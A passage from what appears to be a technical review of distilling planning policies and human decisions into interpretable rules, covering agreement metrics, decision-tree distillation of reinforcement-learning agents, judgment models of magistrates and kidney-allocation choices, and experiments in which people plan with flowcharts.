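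The wording has again changed from a 48 anywhere on the board to a 48 on the latest click. This matters less in a procedure than in a flowchart, because the step ends the first time a 48 appears. A planner who then clicks by accident has no instruction to start again.

The dictionary's terms come from graph theory, where "leaves" are end nodes. The dictionary also uses "roots" for the three first-level nodes, although a tree in graph theory normally has one root, the starting point. A reader who knows the usual meaning could misunderstand an instruction to click all the roots.

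Becker and colleagues' dictionary has slots for the action, the object and the reward, so one formula can produce instructions for different tasks. For planning a road trip, "end nodes" became the most distant hotels and "48" became the lowest possible price. For choosing a mortgage, they became the most long-term interest rates and the lowest possible rate. The researchers tested several wordings and kept those that people followed most often, which may not be the ones that describe the formula most exactly. In the mortgage experiment, the lowest possible rate never appeared, so that part of the instruction had no effect.

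Even with a fixed dictionary, the published formula and text can disagree. Skirzyński and colleagues print a formula for the strategy that Human-Interpret assigned to the most rounds. The formula's second step applies if the previous click revealed the highest value. In the accompanying text, the planner stops in that case and otherwise opens the sibling of the node just clicked. The text makes more sense, so the formula may be a misprint, but a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect a problem.

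### When a language model does the wording

A language model could write more natural instructions than the dictionary, but it may word the same predicate differently each time. A researcher can check the dictionary's phrases once and reuse them. "Open end nodes until you find a big number" is easier to read than the dictionary's version, but a planner who counts +24 as big would open about 2.0 nodes a round on average, compared with 3.3 under the original rule.

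A simulation would catch this error. Someone who has not seen the formula could translate the text back into predicates, and the researcher could then run both versions on the same boards. This test would miss an added explanation such as "because the end nodes matter most", since the clicks would be identical. When the text describes a person, such an explanation attributes a reason to them that is in neither the clicks nor the formula, so someone also has to compare the wording with the formula.

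## How closely does the rule match the policy?

Suppose a policy for the rising setting opens the end nodes from left to right until +48 appears or all six are open. The example rule stops under the same conditions but allows any order. Both earn about 39.7 points a round, because the six end nodes are equally good. But the policy always starts with the leftmost end node, while the rule starts there only one time in six. Whether the two match therefore depends on whether a researcher compares their scores or their clicks.

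### What each measure counts

Action agreement is the share of situations in which the rule and the policy choose the same action. When a rule permits several actions, the researcher can draw one at random and compare it with the policy's action, or check only whether the rule permits the policy's action. Random draws penalise a rule for leaving open a choice that makes no difference, while checking only permission favours rules that permit too much.

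Top-*k* agreement is the share of situations in which the policy's first choice is among the *k* actions that the simpler model ranks highest. It counts near misses as agreement, but it requires a model that ranks actions, and a DNF formula only permits or forbids them. It is also a weak test when the policy uses only a few actions, because any list containing them will score well.

The return ratio compares rewards and ignores actions. It also changes if the same number of points is added to every round. A rule that earns 7.03 points when the policy earns 9.33 has a ratio of 75%, but if every round included an extra 100 points, the same clicks would have a ratio of 98%. Human-Interpret's reward divergence, the difference in reward divided by the best policy's reward, also ignores actions, and the extra points would shrink it.

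Support is the share of demonstrations that AI-Interpret kept when it built the rule. It doesn't measure how the finished rule behaves. The rule may permit many of the clicks in a cluster that AI-Interpret dropped, and even a rule with high support may permit clicks the policy would never make.

The table below compares four rules with the left-to-right policy on the boards that policy produces. The values are calculated from the reward probabilities, and the agreement figures include the decision to stop.

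| Rule | Same action | Policy's action permitted | Stops matched | Return ratio | Reward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End nodes in any order until +48 | 46% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| All six end nodes, left to right | 82% | 82% | 24% | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| First three end nodes, left to right | 67% | 67% | 56% | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Every hidden node in any order | 8% | 77% | 0% | 0.84 | −0.16 |

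The rule that opens all six end nodes has the highest agreement under random draws, although it has no condition for stopping early. The policy stops only once a round, so a rule can be wrong about most stops and lose little agreement. All four rules would pass AI-Interpret's threshold of 0.7 and stay within Human-Interpret's limit of 0.2. A reader who wants to know when a planner stops therefore needs the agreement on stops alone.

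### AI-Interpret's benchmarks

Skirzyński and colleagues tested AI-Interpret on 12 benchmarks, with 10 runs on each. Each benchmark combined one of four reward settings with 8, 64 or 128 rounds played by the best policy, which the algorithm received as input. Three of the settings are described earlier. In the fourth, the values rise more gently, from ±1 and ±2 on the first level to ±10 and ±20 on the third.

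AI-Interpret's rules earned 87.3% of the best policy's return on average, compared with 31.1% for a version without clustering and 19.5% for LPP on its own. When the version without clustering fails to find a formula, it discards a random half of the demonstrations and tries again.

These averages count a failed run as zero, since a planner without a rule clicks nothing and earns nothing on average. AI-Interpret found a rule in all 120 runs, the version without clustering in 40, and LPP in 26. In their successful runs, the two weaker methods earned roughly 93% and 90% on average. These figures don't make them better methods, because most of their successes came in the rising setting, where good rules are easy to find. They do show that clustering mainly helps the algorithm find an acceptable rule at all. The acceptance test also raises the 87.3% average, because it keeps AI-Interpret from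 outputting a rule that earns much less than 70%.

| Setting | AI-Interpret's return | AI-Interpret's support | Successes without clustering (of 30) | Successes of LPP (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 98.9% | 83.8% | 27 | 18 |
| Falling | 94.1% | 52.8% | 2 | 1 |
| Constant | 80.3% | 52.4% | 7 | 6 |
| Gently rising | 75.8% | 48.6% | 4 | 1 |

The rules covered 59% of the demonstrations on average, and only one covered them all. In the falling setting, the algorithm set aside almost half of the best policy's decisions and still recovered 94% of that policy's return.

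The ten runs on each benchmark always gave the same rule when the algorithm learned from 64 or 128 rounds, but often gave different rules when it learned from only eight. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this variation by entropy, which reached 2.3 in the constant and gently rising settings. That is the maximum for ten runs, so every run must have produced a different rule. In the constant setting, those ten rules averaged 91% of the best return, while the single rule found from 128 rounds earned 75%. Many different rules can earn a high return, so a high return is weak evidence that any one of them describes the policy.

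For the experiments with people, the researchers picked one rule per setting:

| Setting | Rule's average score | Best policy's average score | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 39.17 | 39.97 | 98% |
| Falling | 28.47 | 30.14 | 94% |
| Constant | 7.03 | 9.33 | 75% |

The rule for the falling setting is to open all three first-level nodes and then move. Once one of them shows +48, the best policy leaves the rest hidden, because another node could at best equal it and so isn't worth the fee. In 44% of rounds, +48 appears within the first two clicks, and the rule then makes at least one click that the best policy would not. Adding "until +48 appears" would raise the rule's score by only about 0.7 points, so a test based on reward hardly detects the difference.

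### Agreement and performance in larger policies

Recent work on distilled trees also shows that matching a policy's actions is different from matching its score. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to run a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations. The network relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected, and it can choose among 219 actions. They collected states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit and distilled the network's choices in those states into a decision tree with 100 leaves.

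The tree's first choice matched the network's in 78.3% of test states, and the network's first choice was among the tree's top three in 99.9%. These figures are less impressive because a single leaf, which always recommends the same switch at substation 8, covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states are similar, always recommending that switch would differ from the tree's first choice in about a tenth of them, and so would match the network's in at least about 68%. Two actions also dominate the network's behaviour, so a list of three will usually include the network's first choice. Agreement figures are more informative when reported alongside the score for a constant answer.

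Over 100 test episodes, the tree earned 23% more reward than the network it learned from. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. Training had left the network somewhat random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. The tree also learned only from stressed states, where decisions matter.

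The tree also used different information from the network. Scrambling the data on line loads affected the network most, while the tree depended mainly on which equipment was connected where. Although the tree is the better controller, it would mislead an engineer who read it to learn what the network responds to. A random forest of 100 larger trees agreed with the network in only 63.3% of states and earned almost the same reward as the single tree.

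In two Atari games, closer agreement with the network did not mean better play. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) fitted simple models to networks that play MsPacman and RoadRunner. In MsPacman, one logistic regression agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played badly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree outscored its network despite agreeing with it in only 54.7% of states.

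The low agreement may be partly due to the small training sets. The method fits each model to one borderline state for every pair of actions, or 36 states in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. A later version, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), fitted the models to all the states that the network visited. Decision trees again generally did better than linear or logistic regression.

In the later paper, one of the MsPacman networks took the same action throughout its recorded play. A model that always predicts this action would match that play perfectly without explaining how the network chooses. Even a tree that matches the network closely is hard to read in these games, because its inputs are 16 unnamed numbers computed from the screen. A typical test in the tree is whether feature 12 is below 14,173.

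Researchers can also choose to accept less agreement with the original policy in exchange for more reward. Like VIPER, *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) gives more weight to the decisions that most affect the return. In trading, for instance, the simple policy should copy the expert during large price changes, when most of the profit is made.

High agreement is possible if the tree may be very large. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled networks that steer a team of drones across a 20 × 20 grid. The drones exchange messages and look for three targets. Each drone gets its own tree, and agreement rises with the number of questions the tree may ask in a row:

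| Maximum depth | Agreement | Decision nodes per tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | – |
| 12 | 95.4% | – |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

The last 0.4 percentage points take about 2,400 more nodes. The choice of inputs made a far bigger difference. Trees of depth 15 reached 78.2% with the drones' raw observations and 97.9% with features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. A rule that fits badly may therefore need better predicates more than extra conditions. Farooq and Iqbal intend the full trees for verification by computer. For human inspection, they suggest extracting branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to situations where a collision is likely.

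### How small differences add up

Agreement figures describe single decisions, but a plan is a series of decisions. If a tree matches a policy in 78.3% of decisions and its mismatches are independent, it matches five decisions in a row about 29% of the time (0.783⁵). Under the same assumption, a drone's tree with 97.9% agreement would match all 200 steps of an episode only 1.4% of the time.

Mismatches usually cluster in particular situations. In the drone study, 68% of them occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7% occurred close to another drone, where a wrong move could cause a crash. This probably explains why the trees matched the networks more closely on safety than on success. The collision probability was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, but the trees found all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, compared with 48.2% for the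 networks.

General guarantees can't rely on such patterns, so they must cover the worst case. Under one bound in the paper, the probability of a bad event is higher with the network than with the tree by at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate. Here that is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

A mismatch can also take the rule to boards that the policy never produces, which the agreement figures don't cover. In the worst case, a single error ruins every later step. If each step carries a risk ε of the first error, the expected number of ruined steps in a series of *H* can reach

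ε*H* + ε(*H* − 1) + … + ε = ε*H*(*H* + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 1.8 steps out of 13, the most decisions a round of the planning task can contain. For 200 steps it gives 402, which exceeds the total number of steps. Growth with the square of *H* is a known worst case, and according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), it can occur in problems with only three states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors appear to compound less when actions are discrete, like clicks, than in continuous control, where they can grow exponentially.

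Some mismatches also lose more reward than others, as VIPER's weights reflect, and a better guarantee takes this into account. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, distils a network into an ordered list of logical rules and examines how much reward the list can lose. The standard bound on this loss is 2*R*ε/(1 − γ)², where *R* is the largest possible reward per step, ε is the disagreement rate and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the bound is 200*R*. No two policies can differ by more than that, so at this γ the bound is useless unless disagreement stays below 1%.

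The sharper version starts from an exact identity:

*J*(π) − *J*(π_*f*) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ *d*(*s*) *A*(*s*).

The left side is the policy's expected return minus the rule's. The sum runs over the states where the two disagree. *d*(*s*) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state *s*, and *A*(*s*) is the reward gained by taking the policy's action in *s* and following the rule afterwards, instead of following the rule throughout. On a task with a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states, the resulting bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the standard one.

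The identity explains the differences in the table of four rules. The planning task has no discounting, so the expected number of visits to a state replaces *d*(*s*)/(1 − γ). When the rule permits end nodes in any order, *A*(*s*) is zero in every state of disagreement, so the disagreements don't lower the score. The rule that opens all six end nodes disagrees with the policy only after +48 has appeared, and each disagreement loses one point for every end node still hidden. The policy leaves an average of 2.7 end nodes hidden, so this rule earns exactly 2.7 fewer points on average.

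Garrido-Merchán's method also edits the finished rules and keeps any edit that raises the return. These edits make the rules a worse description of the policy. The edited rules beat the network in all 15 runs when the network had only limited training.

### When no short rule is faithful

Some policies have no short DNF rule or small decision tree that matches them. For example, TREPAN can write "at least *m* of *n*" criteria directly, but "at least three of five reasons" needs ten conjunctions in DNF. A decision tree for the same criterion contains 19 questions, whatever their order, while the largest tree in AI-Interpret's benchmarks had eight nodes.

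The formula becomes harder to interpret when some reasons count for more than others. Imagine a loan officer who gives 3 points for a steady income, 2 each for savings and long employment, and 1 each for a guarantor and a local address. The officer approves any application with at least 5 points. The shortest DNF formula has five conjunctions:

- income and savings;
- income and long employment;
- income, guarantor and local address;
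- savings, long employment and guarantor;
- savings, long employment and local address.

If the officer becomes slightly stricter and requires 6 points, the formula has six conjunctions, none of which were in the original five. A reader comparing the two lists would see unrelated sets of criteria, even though the officer's weights are the same and only the threshold has changed.

With numerical inputs, a rule built from conditions such as "income above 3,000" can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate a slanted boundary, such as a limit on a weighted sum, with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that the staircase can come as close as desired, but a closer match takes more rules. If each of *d* inputs has *B* possible cut-off points, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*, while the number of rules grows at least in proportion to *B*^(*d*−1). With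 five inputs, halving the guaranteed error makes the list of rules about 16 times as long.

A researcher can avoid this by making the sum itself a predicate. The vocabulary for the planning task includes such a predicate, "stopping now would earn at least 30", which adds up the visible values along a path. The formula stays short only because someone guessed in advance which quantities the planner adds up.

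Repetition causes a similar difficulty. Some networks apply the same local step repeatedly to every part of a graph. According to *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), such a procedure can't in general be turned into an efficient decision tree, because an ordinary tree has no loop and must include each repetition separately. The paper instead distils the repeated step and keeps the loop around it.

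Most functions that a neural network can represent have no equivalent small tree. Boix-Adserà (2024) proves in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that a small tree can be extracted efficiently if the network already computes one implicitly and each of the tree's intermediate results, such as "hidden AND end node", can be read from the network's internal activity as a weighted sum. The algorithm therefore needs access to that internal activity as well as the network's outputs. For arbitrary inputs, its running time also grows with 2^*r*, where *r* is the depth of the tree. This factor is 32 for a depth of five and about a million for a depth of 20.

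If a perfect match is possible, few examples are needed in principle. The number is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the risk of exceeding it. An error of 1% and a risk of 5% require roughly 300 examples, however complicated the network is. This result ignores computing time and assumes that the examples are independent, but successive clicks in a round are not independent. It still suggests that if a rule fits badly after thousands of simulated clicks, the likely cause is the vocabulary, the limit on length or the search, and more simulation won't help.

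The policies that Human-Interpret fits to people score each click by a weighted sum of 19 features, and short DNF rules represent such sums badly. A short rule can still match the policy if a few weights dominate. For example, if "end node" outweighs all the other features combined, the policy opens end nodes first, and one condition captures this. But if six or seven features have similar weights, the choice on every board depends on their combined effect, and a short rule can reproduce only the most common outcomes.

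## Does the rule show how the person actually decides?

A distilled rule may match its policy but predict people's clicks badly, or predict the clicks well but be wrong about why people made them. Researchers can check the match with the policy by simulation, but to check the predictions they need recorded human decisions, preferably ones they didn't use to build the rule. Showing that the rule states a person's criteria takes further evidence, because people with different criteria often make the same choices.

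### Human-Interpret against the manual analysis

Skirzyński and colleagues tested Human-Interpret on the experiment from which Jain and colleagues had compiled a list of 79 strategies by hand. A typical set of ten runs returned five strategies, four of which were on that list.

| Rule | Share of rounds, Human-Interpret | Share of rounds, manual analysis | Agreement between rule and policy | Human operations that followed the rule | Fit per operation |
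|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End nodes, sibling by sibling, until +48 | 31% | 0.36% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Do not click | 22.6% | 13.2% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| End nodes in any order until +48 | 16.7% | 36.6% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| All end nodes, sibling by sibling | 6.3% | not on the list | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Click at random or stop | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four of the final five strategies were correct, which gives a precision of 0.8. Recall, the share of known strategies that the method finds, is 0.4, because the final five included four of the ten manual strategies that Human-Interpret had rediscovered across 21 runs. Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the labels "precision" and "recall" in the preprint, but the counts are consistent only with the labels used here, which match the journal's table. Using ten as the denominator is generous, since recall measured against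 all 79 manual strategies would be 5%.

Most of the missing strategies are rare. Skirzyński and colleagues report that the four confirmed strategies cover 51% of people's planning operations, but that figure is the sum of the strategies' shares of rounds in the manual analysis. One strategy, opening end nodes in any order until +48 appears, accounts for most of it.

The automatic analysis took about 20 days and the manual one about 120. The manual analysis took less time per strategy (1.5 days versus 4), but part of the automatic analysis ran unattended on a computer.

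"Confirmed" here means that two analyses of the same clicks produced the same description. Jain worked on both, and neither establishes what the participants were thinking. The test also counts any strategy missing from the manual list as noise. Human-Interpret was built partly to find real strategies that the researchers had overlooked, but finding one would lower its precision.

### Fit to the policy and fit to people

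With clusters weighted by size, the rules agreed with their policies on about 85% of simulated operations, but their fit to people's own operations was only about 65%. This fit is the average probability that the rules gave to people's operations, divided by what that average would have been if people had followed the rules perfectly. The share of people's operations that followed the rules was higher, roughly 75% if each rule in the table is weighted by its share of rounds.

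The rule "Do not click" has the largest gap. It agreed perfectly with its policy, but only 46% of the human operations in its clusters followed it. The rule permits only stopping, and every round contains exactly one stop, so people in these clusters made about 1.2 clicks a round on average. This means they planned a little, although the rule describes them as not planning at all.

The fit of 0.26 follows from the 46%. If the rule's error rate is set to 54% to match the data, the rule gives stopping a probability of 0.46 and splits the remaining 0.54 evenly among twelve clicks, at 0.045 each. The average over the recorded operations is then 0.46 × 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.045, or about 0.24. Someone who always followed the rule would score 1.

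The random rule has the opposite problem. It permits every operation, so its fit to human operations is a perfect 1, but its agreement with its policy is only 0.53. Agreement is the average of the share of the policy's operations that the rule permits and the share of the rule's operations that the policy permits. The first share is 100%, so the second can be only about 6%. Because a rule can fit perfectly by permitting everything, fit needs to be compared with random clicking. Human-Interpret's rules made people's operations about 3.0 times as probable as random clicking did, and the manual strategies made them 3.9 times as probable.

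Human-Interpret missed one of the three most common strategies on the manual list for lack of a predicate meaning "second-highest value". People used this strategy in about 6% of rounds, opening end nodes in random order and stopping after revealing two +24s in a row.

Such a gap can be hard to see in an overall fit figure. Suppose the person also stops at +48. Two consecutive +24s would then end the search early in only about 13% of rounds, or four out of 30. In all the others, the person's clicks would follow the rule "end nodes in any order until +48" exactly. A researcher might dismiss the four early stops as slips, although all four came right after two consecutive +24s.

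Skirzyński and colleagues propose a version of the algorithm that would show the researcher which rounds a rule explains hardly better than random clicking does. The researcher would add predicates to cover those rounds and run the algorithm again, until the number of such rounds stopped falling. This would help to identify the early stops. With a 10% error rate, the rule about +48 gives the operations in a round of +24, +24, stop an average probability of 0.11, compared with 0.08 for random clicking. In a round of +24, −24, +48, stop, which obeys the rule, the average is 0.36.

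### Testing two rules against each other

Two of the five rules differ only in whether the person opens an end node's sibling next. Human-Interpret assigned 31% of rounds to the sibling version, and the manual analysis assigned it 0.36%. The clicks are more probable under the sibling rule than under the manual strategies, so Skirzyński and colleagues suspect that the manual analysis counted many of these rounds as the more general strategy.

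We can use a person's clicks to choose between the two rules. After the person opens one end node and does not find +48, five end nodes remain hidden. The probability that they open the sibling next is 1/5 under "any end node" and 1 under "sibling first". Each time they open the sibling, the odds in favour of "sibling first" are multiplied by five, so five such observations multiply the odds by 5⁵, or 3,125.

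Allowing for slips doesn't weaken this evidence if both rules have the same error rate, because it lowers both probabilities in the same proportion. The allowance matters when the person opens some other end node, because without it a single such click would rule out "sibling first". With a 10% error rate, the click only lowers the odds by a factor of about 20. Five siblings and one other end node would still favour "sibling first" by about 160 to 1.

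The sibling rule also needs an extra predicate, which puts it at a disadvantage of 14,206 to 1 if all predicates are equally probable beforehand. It takes six observations to overcome that, which together favor the sibling rule by 15,625 to 1.

These odds compare only the two rules the researcher thought of. The map in this experiment has its start in the centre, so a person might work round the outer nodes clockwise. If they always began with the first node of a pair, they would open its sibling next every time. Human-Interpret could not find this rule because its vocabulary has no predicate for position on the screen. The third click would help distinguish the clockwise rule from "sibling first". At that point, "sibling first" gives each of the four hidden end nodes a probability of 1/4, while the clockwise rule predicts one of them with certainty. A researcher could also redraw the map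 with siblings far apart.

Some rules, such as stopping at the best value and stopping once a path is worth at least 30 points, give the same decisions on every board that an end-node planner reaches in the original task. A researcher has to change the task to tell them apart, for example by replacing +24 with +36. A planner who wants 30 points stops after revealing +36, while one who wants the best value continues. The test works only if the new value doesn't make the person rethink the whole strategy.

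### Models of individual magistrates

Psychologists were modelling the decisions of individual professionals decades before anyone distilled planning policies into rules. In judgment analysis, a researcher shows one person many cases that vary on the same pieces of information, called cues, and fits a model to that person's decisions. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) did this with 81 English magistrates. Magistrates are judges, most of them unpaid members of the public, who decide whether a defendant waits for the next hearing on unconditional bail, on bail with conditions, or in custody.

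Dhami fitted each magistrate's model to 27 hypothetical cases and tested it on seven others. Each case had nine cues: the defendant's gender, race, age, community ties, and previous convictions and bail record; the seriousness of the offence; the strength of the prosecution's case; the prosecution's request; and the police's earlier decision. The models predicted whether the magistrate would choose unconditional bail or something more punitive.

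Two of the models use all the cues. Franklin's rule gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues that point towards a punitive decision, and compares the total with a threshold. Dawes' rule counts those cues without weighting them. The third model, the Matching Heuristic, ignores most of the information, which psychologists call being fast and frugal. It checks cues one at a time and predicts a punitive decision as soon as one of them has a critical value. Written as a logical formula, it is a DNF rule in which every alternative has a single condition, such as *serious offence OR prosecution requests conditions*.

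One magistrate made a punitive decision in a case where four of the nine cues pointed towards one. Under Franklin's rule, the weights of those four cues came to 2.84, below the threshold of 3.52, so the rule predicted unconditional bail, as did Dawes' rule. The Matching Heuristic for this magistrate used only the seriousness of the offence, and it correctly predicted the punitive decision.

| Model | Correct on the 27 fitted cases | Correct on the 7 new cases |
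|---|---|---|
| Matching Heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Franklin's rule | 73.6% | 59.3% |
| Dawes' rule | 69.4% | 63.0% |

For 61 of the 81 magistrates, the best version of the Matching Heuristic used a single cue. The fitted cases give no reason to prefer the heuristic to Franklin's rule. The heuristic did better than Franklin's rule on the new cases, but the three models did not differ significantly when tested together. For 57 magistrates, the model that did best on the new cases was not the one that had done best on the fitted cases.

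With so few decisions, a one-cue rule can fit by luck. If someone decided 27 cases by tossing a coin, the best of nine unrelated cues would still match about 18 of the decisions, or 67%. Only testing on new cases can reveal such a lucky fit, and each magistrate had seven. Franklin's rule was also not a very strong alternative to compare against. Dhami could not use logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the best weights, because 27 cases are too few for nine cues, so Franklin's rule used cruder weights.

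Dhami's later paper, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, found a similar result for real bail decisions. A simple heuristic predicted the decisions of two courts better than a more complex model that followed the principles of due process. The courts seemed to rely on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. But in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) compared the Matching Heuristic with weighing models on 639 traffic-court files and did not find it superior. They selected the best number of variables for each model and tested the models on data they had not used to fit them. The advantage of one-cue rules may therefore depend on the court, the type of decision or how researchers build the competing models.

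### Similar predictions from different processes

Even if a one-cue rule predicts every decision a magistrate makes, the magistrate may be using more than one cue. Suppose a magistrate gives a serious offence 9 points and each of the other eight cues 1 point, and makes a punitive decision at 9 points or more. The other cues can never add up to more than 8, so the decision is punitive exactly when the offence is serious. This magistrate considers all nine cues but makes the same decisions as one who considers only the offence, so more cases of the same kind would not show which method a magistrate uses.

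A record of what each magistrate looked at, like the clicks in Mouselab-MDP, could distinguish them, because the one who uses only the charge has no reason to read further. But such a record shows only what a person saw, and they may have ignored some of it.

The same difficulty appears in recent models of moral decisions. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, modelled individual people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model first transforms each feature of a patient and then adds up the results:

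P(choose patient 1) = σ(Σ [*h*ᵢ(*x*₁ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*x*₂ᵢ)]).

Here *x*₁ᵢ and *x*₂ᵢ are the two patients' values on feature *i*, such as their numbers of dependents. The model learns a transformation *h*ᵢ for each feature, and σ turns the total difference into a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which *h*ᵢ multiplies the value by a fixed weight, so a second dependent counts as much as the first. The two-stage model can also learn a threshold, so that it matters whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Another version lets one feature change how the others count.

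Cousins and colleagues chose this form partly because some participants in a qualitative study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), described using such thresholds. Other participants said they counted the features favouring each patient.

| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
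| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model and logistic regression predicted people's choices almost equally well, but they can describe the same person differently. In the two-stage model of one participant, having any dependents mattered much more than the exact number, and the years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression showed neither pattern. The two models predicted 78% and 76% of this person's choices, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

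Only the simulated deciders had known rules. One of them gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any who had waited more than six years. It then added random noise to the difference in points. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds and predicted 76% of the decisions. Logistic regression missed the thresholds and still predicted 74%. The noise limits how accurate even the correct rule can be, so the right account of the process predicted only two percentage points more of the decisions than the wrong one.

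This simulation shows that the method can find thresholds when they exist, but not that the human participant used them. Cousins and colleagues also derive the model from general axioms, such as that the order of the two patients should not affect the choice, but they describe these axioms as partly prescriptive. A more direct test would use pairs of patients who are identical except that one has one dependent and the other has three. A person with a pure threshold would have no preference between them, while logistic regression predicts a clear preference.

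### Asking people how they decided

People's own accounts of how they decide provide evidence beyond their choices. Dhami asked the magistrates to rank the nine cues by importance and compared each ranking with the order in that magistrate's Matching Heuristic. Agreement averaged 0.09 on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Most of the heuristics used one cue, so the order of the other eight may mean little. But even among the 61 magistrates with a one-cue heuristic, only 13 ranked that cue first, compared with about seven expected from random rankings.

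The magistrates tended to rank the cues named in the bail law highly and to rate cues such as gender as unimportant, but according to the models, 17% of them used gender. They may not have known what influenced them, or they may have preferred to give the legally proper answer. While Dhami was designing the study, the chairman of one bench wrote to her to object to including race. The magistrates may also have been right, and the models, each based on 27 decisions, may have identified the wrong cue.

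A much larger study found that people know more about their choices than this suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each with nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which method they had used, such as weighing everything or relying on one attribute. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting model with that person's report.

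The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their method correctly in every respect, compared with 17% by chance. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes, and the scientists expected an average correlation of 0.44.

Morris and colleagues argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. In Morris and colleagues' own data, that model best described only 40% of participants. Someone who truthfully reports using one attribute will look mistaken if the researcher fits the wrong model.

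Morris and colleagues tested whether people had worked out their weights afterwards by thinking back over their choices. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights and method accurately. The original participants were not paid for accuracy, but their reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants seem to have known something about their decisions that their choices did not reveal.

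The conditions favoured accurate and frank answers. The researchers told participants at the start to notice how they chose, and asked them about it straight afterwards. Participants also had no professional reason to hide a preference, such as one for large kitchens. A magistrate may be less accurate when describing years of practice from memory, and less frank when the answer could draw criticism.

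The same comparison would work for the planning task. After 30 rounds, a researcher could ask participants which nodes they looked at first and what made them stop, and ask paid observers the same questions about the recorded clicks. An answer such as "I went round clockwise" or "two 24s in a row were good enough" would also identify a predicate missing from the vocabulary. The researcher could then add that predicate and check whether the new rule predicts the person's clicks in further rounds.

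## Do people decide better when they are given such rules?

People usually plan better while they can see a good rule. In five experiments, participants with a flowchart or written steps on the screen looked up more useful information than participants without them, and in four of the five they also earned higher scores. None of these experiments removed the rule to test what people had learned. A tutoring program that gave feedback on every click produced learning that lasted at least a day, but it never showed learners a written rule.

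### Four experiments with flowcharts

Skirzyński and colleagues used the twelve-node tree to test the flowcharts made from AI-Interpret's rules. In the first three experiments, one group planned with a flowchart and a control group planned without one. In the fourth, the comparison group got feedback on its moves. Everyone played ten test rounds. The table gives medians, with the comparison group first.

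| Experiment | Setting | People analysed | Agreement with the flowchart | Score per round | *p* for score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rising | 157 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 33.25 → 36.80 | < .001 |
| 2 | falling | 146 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 22.85 → 24.45 | .14 |
| 3 | constant | 119 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 4.00 → 6.20 | < .001 |
| 4 | all three | 440 | 34.9% → 49.8% | 14.25 → 20.10 | .003 |

The score is the total visible on the most promising path when the participant starts to move, minus the fees for clicking. It measures how well people gathered information, regardless of which path they then took. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, the researchers excluded anyone who never clicked, because such people were probably rushing. This also removed anyone who ignored the flowchart completely.

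The flowchart helped most where people's usual approach works badly. In the rising setting, the share of people whose agreement exceeded 80% went from 9% to 48%. In the falling setting, most people already look at the nearest nodes first, so they had less to gain.

Agreement is also a poor measure of planning in the falling setting. People who follow the flowchart open all three first-level nodes, but the best policy is to stop as soon as one of them shows +48. A control participant who found +48 on the first click and stopped would have planned perfectly, but the two unopened nodes would count as errors and reduce agreement to 33%.

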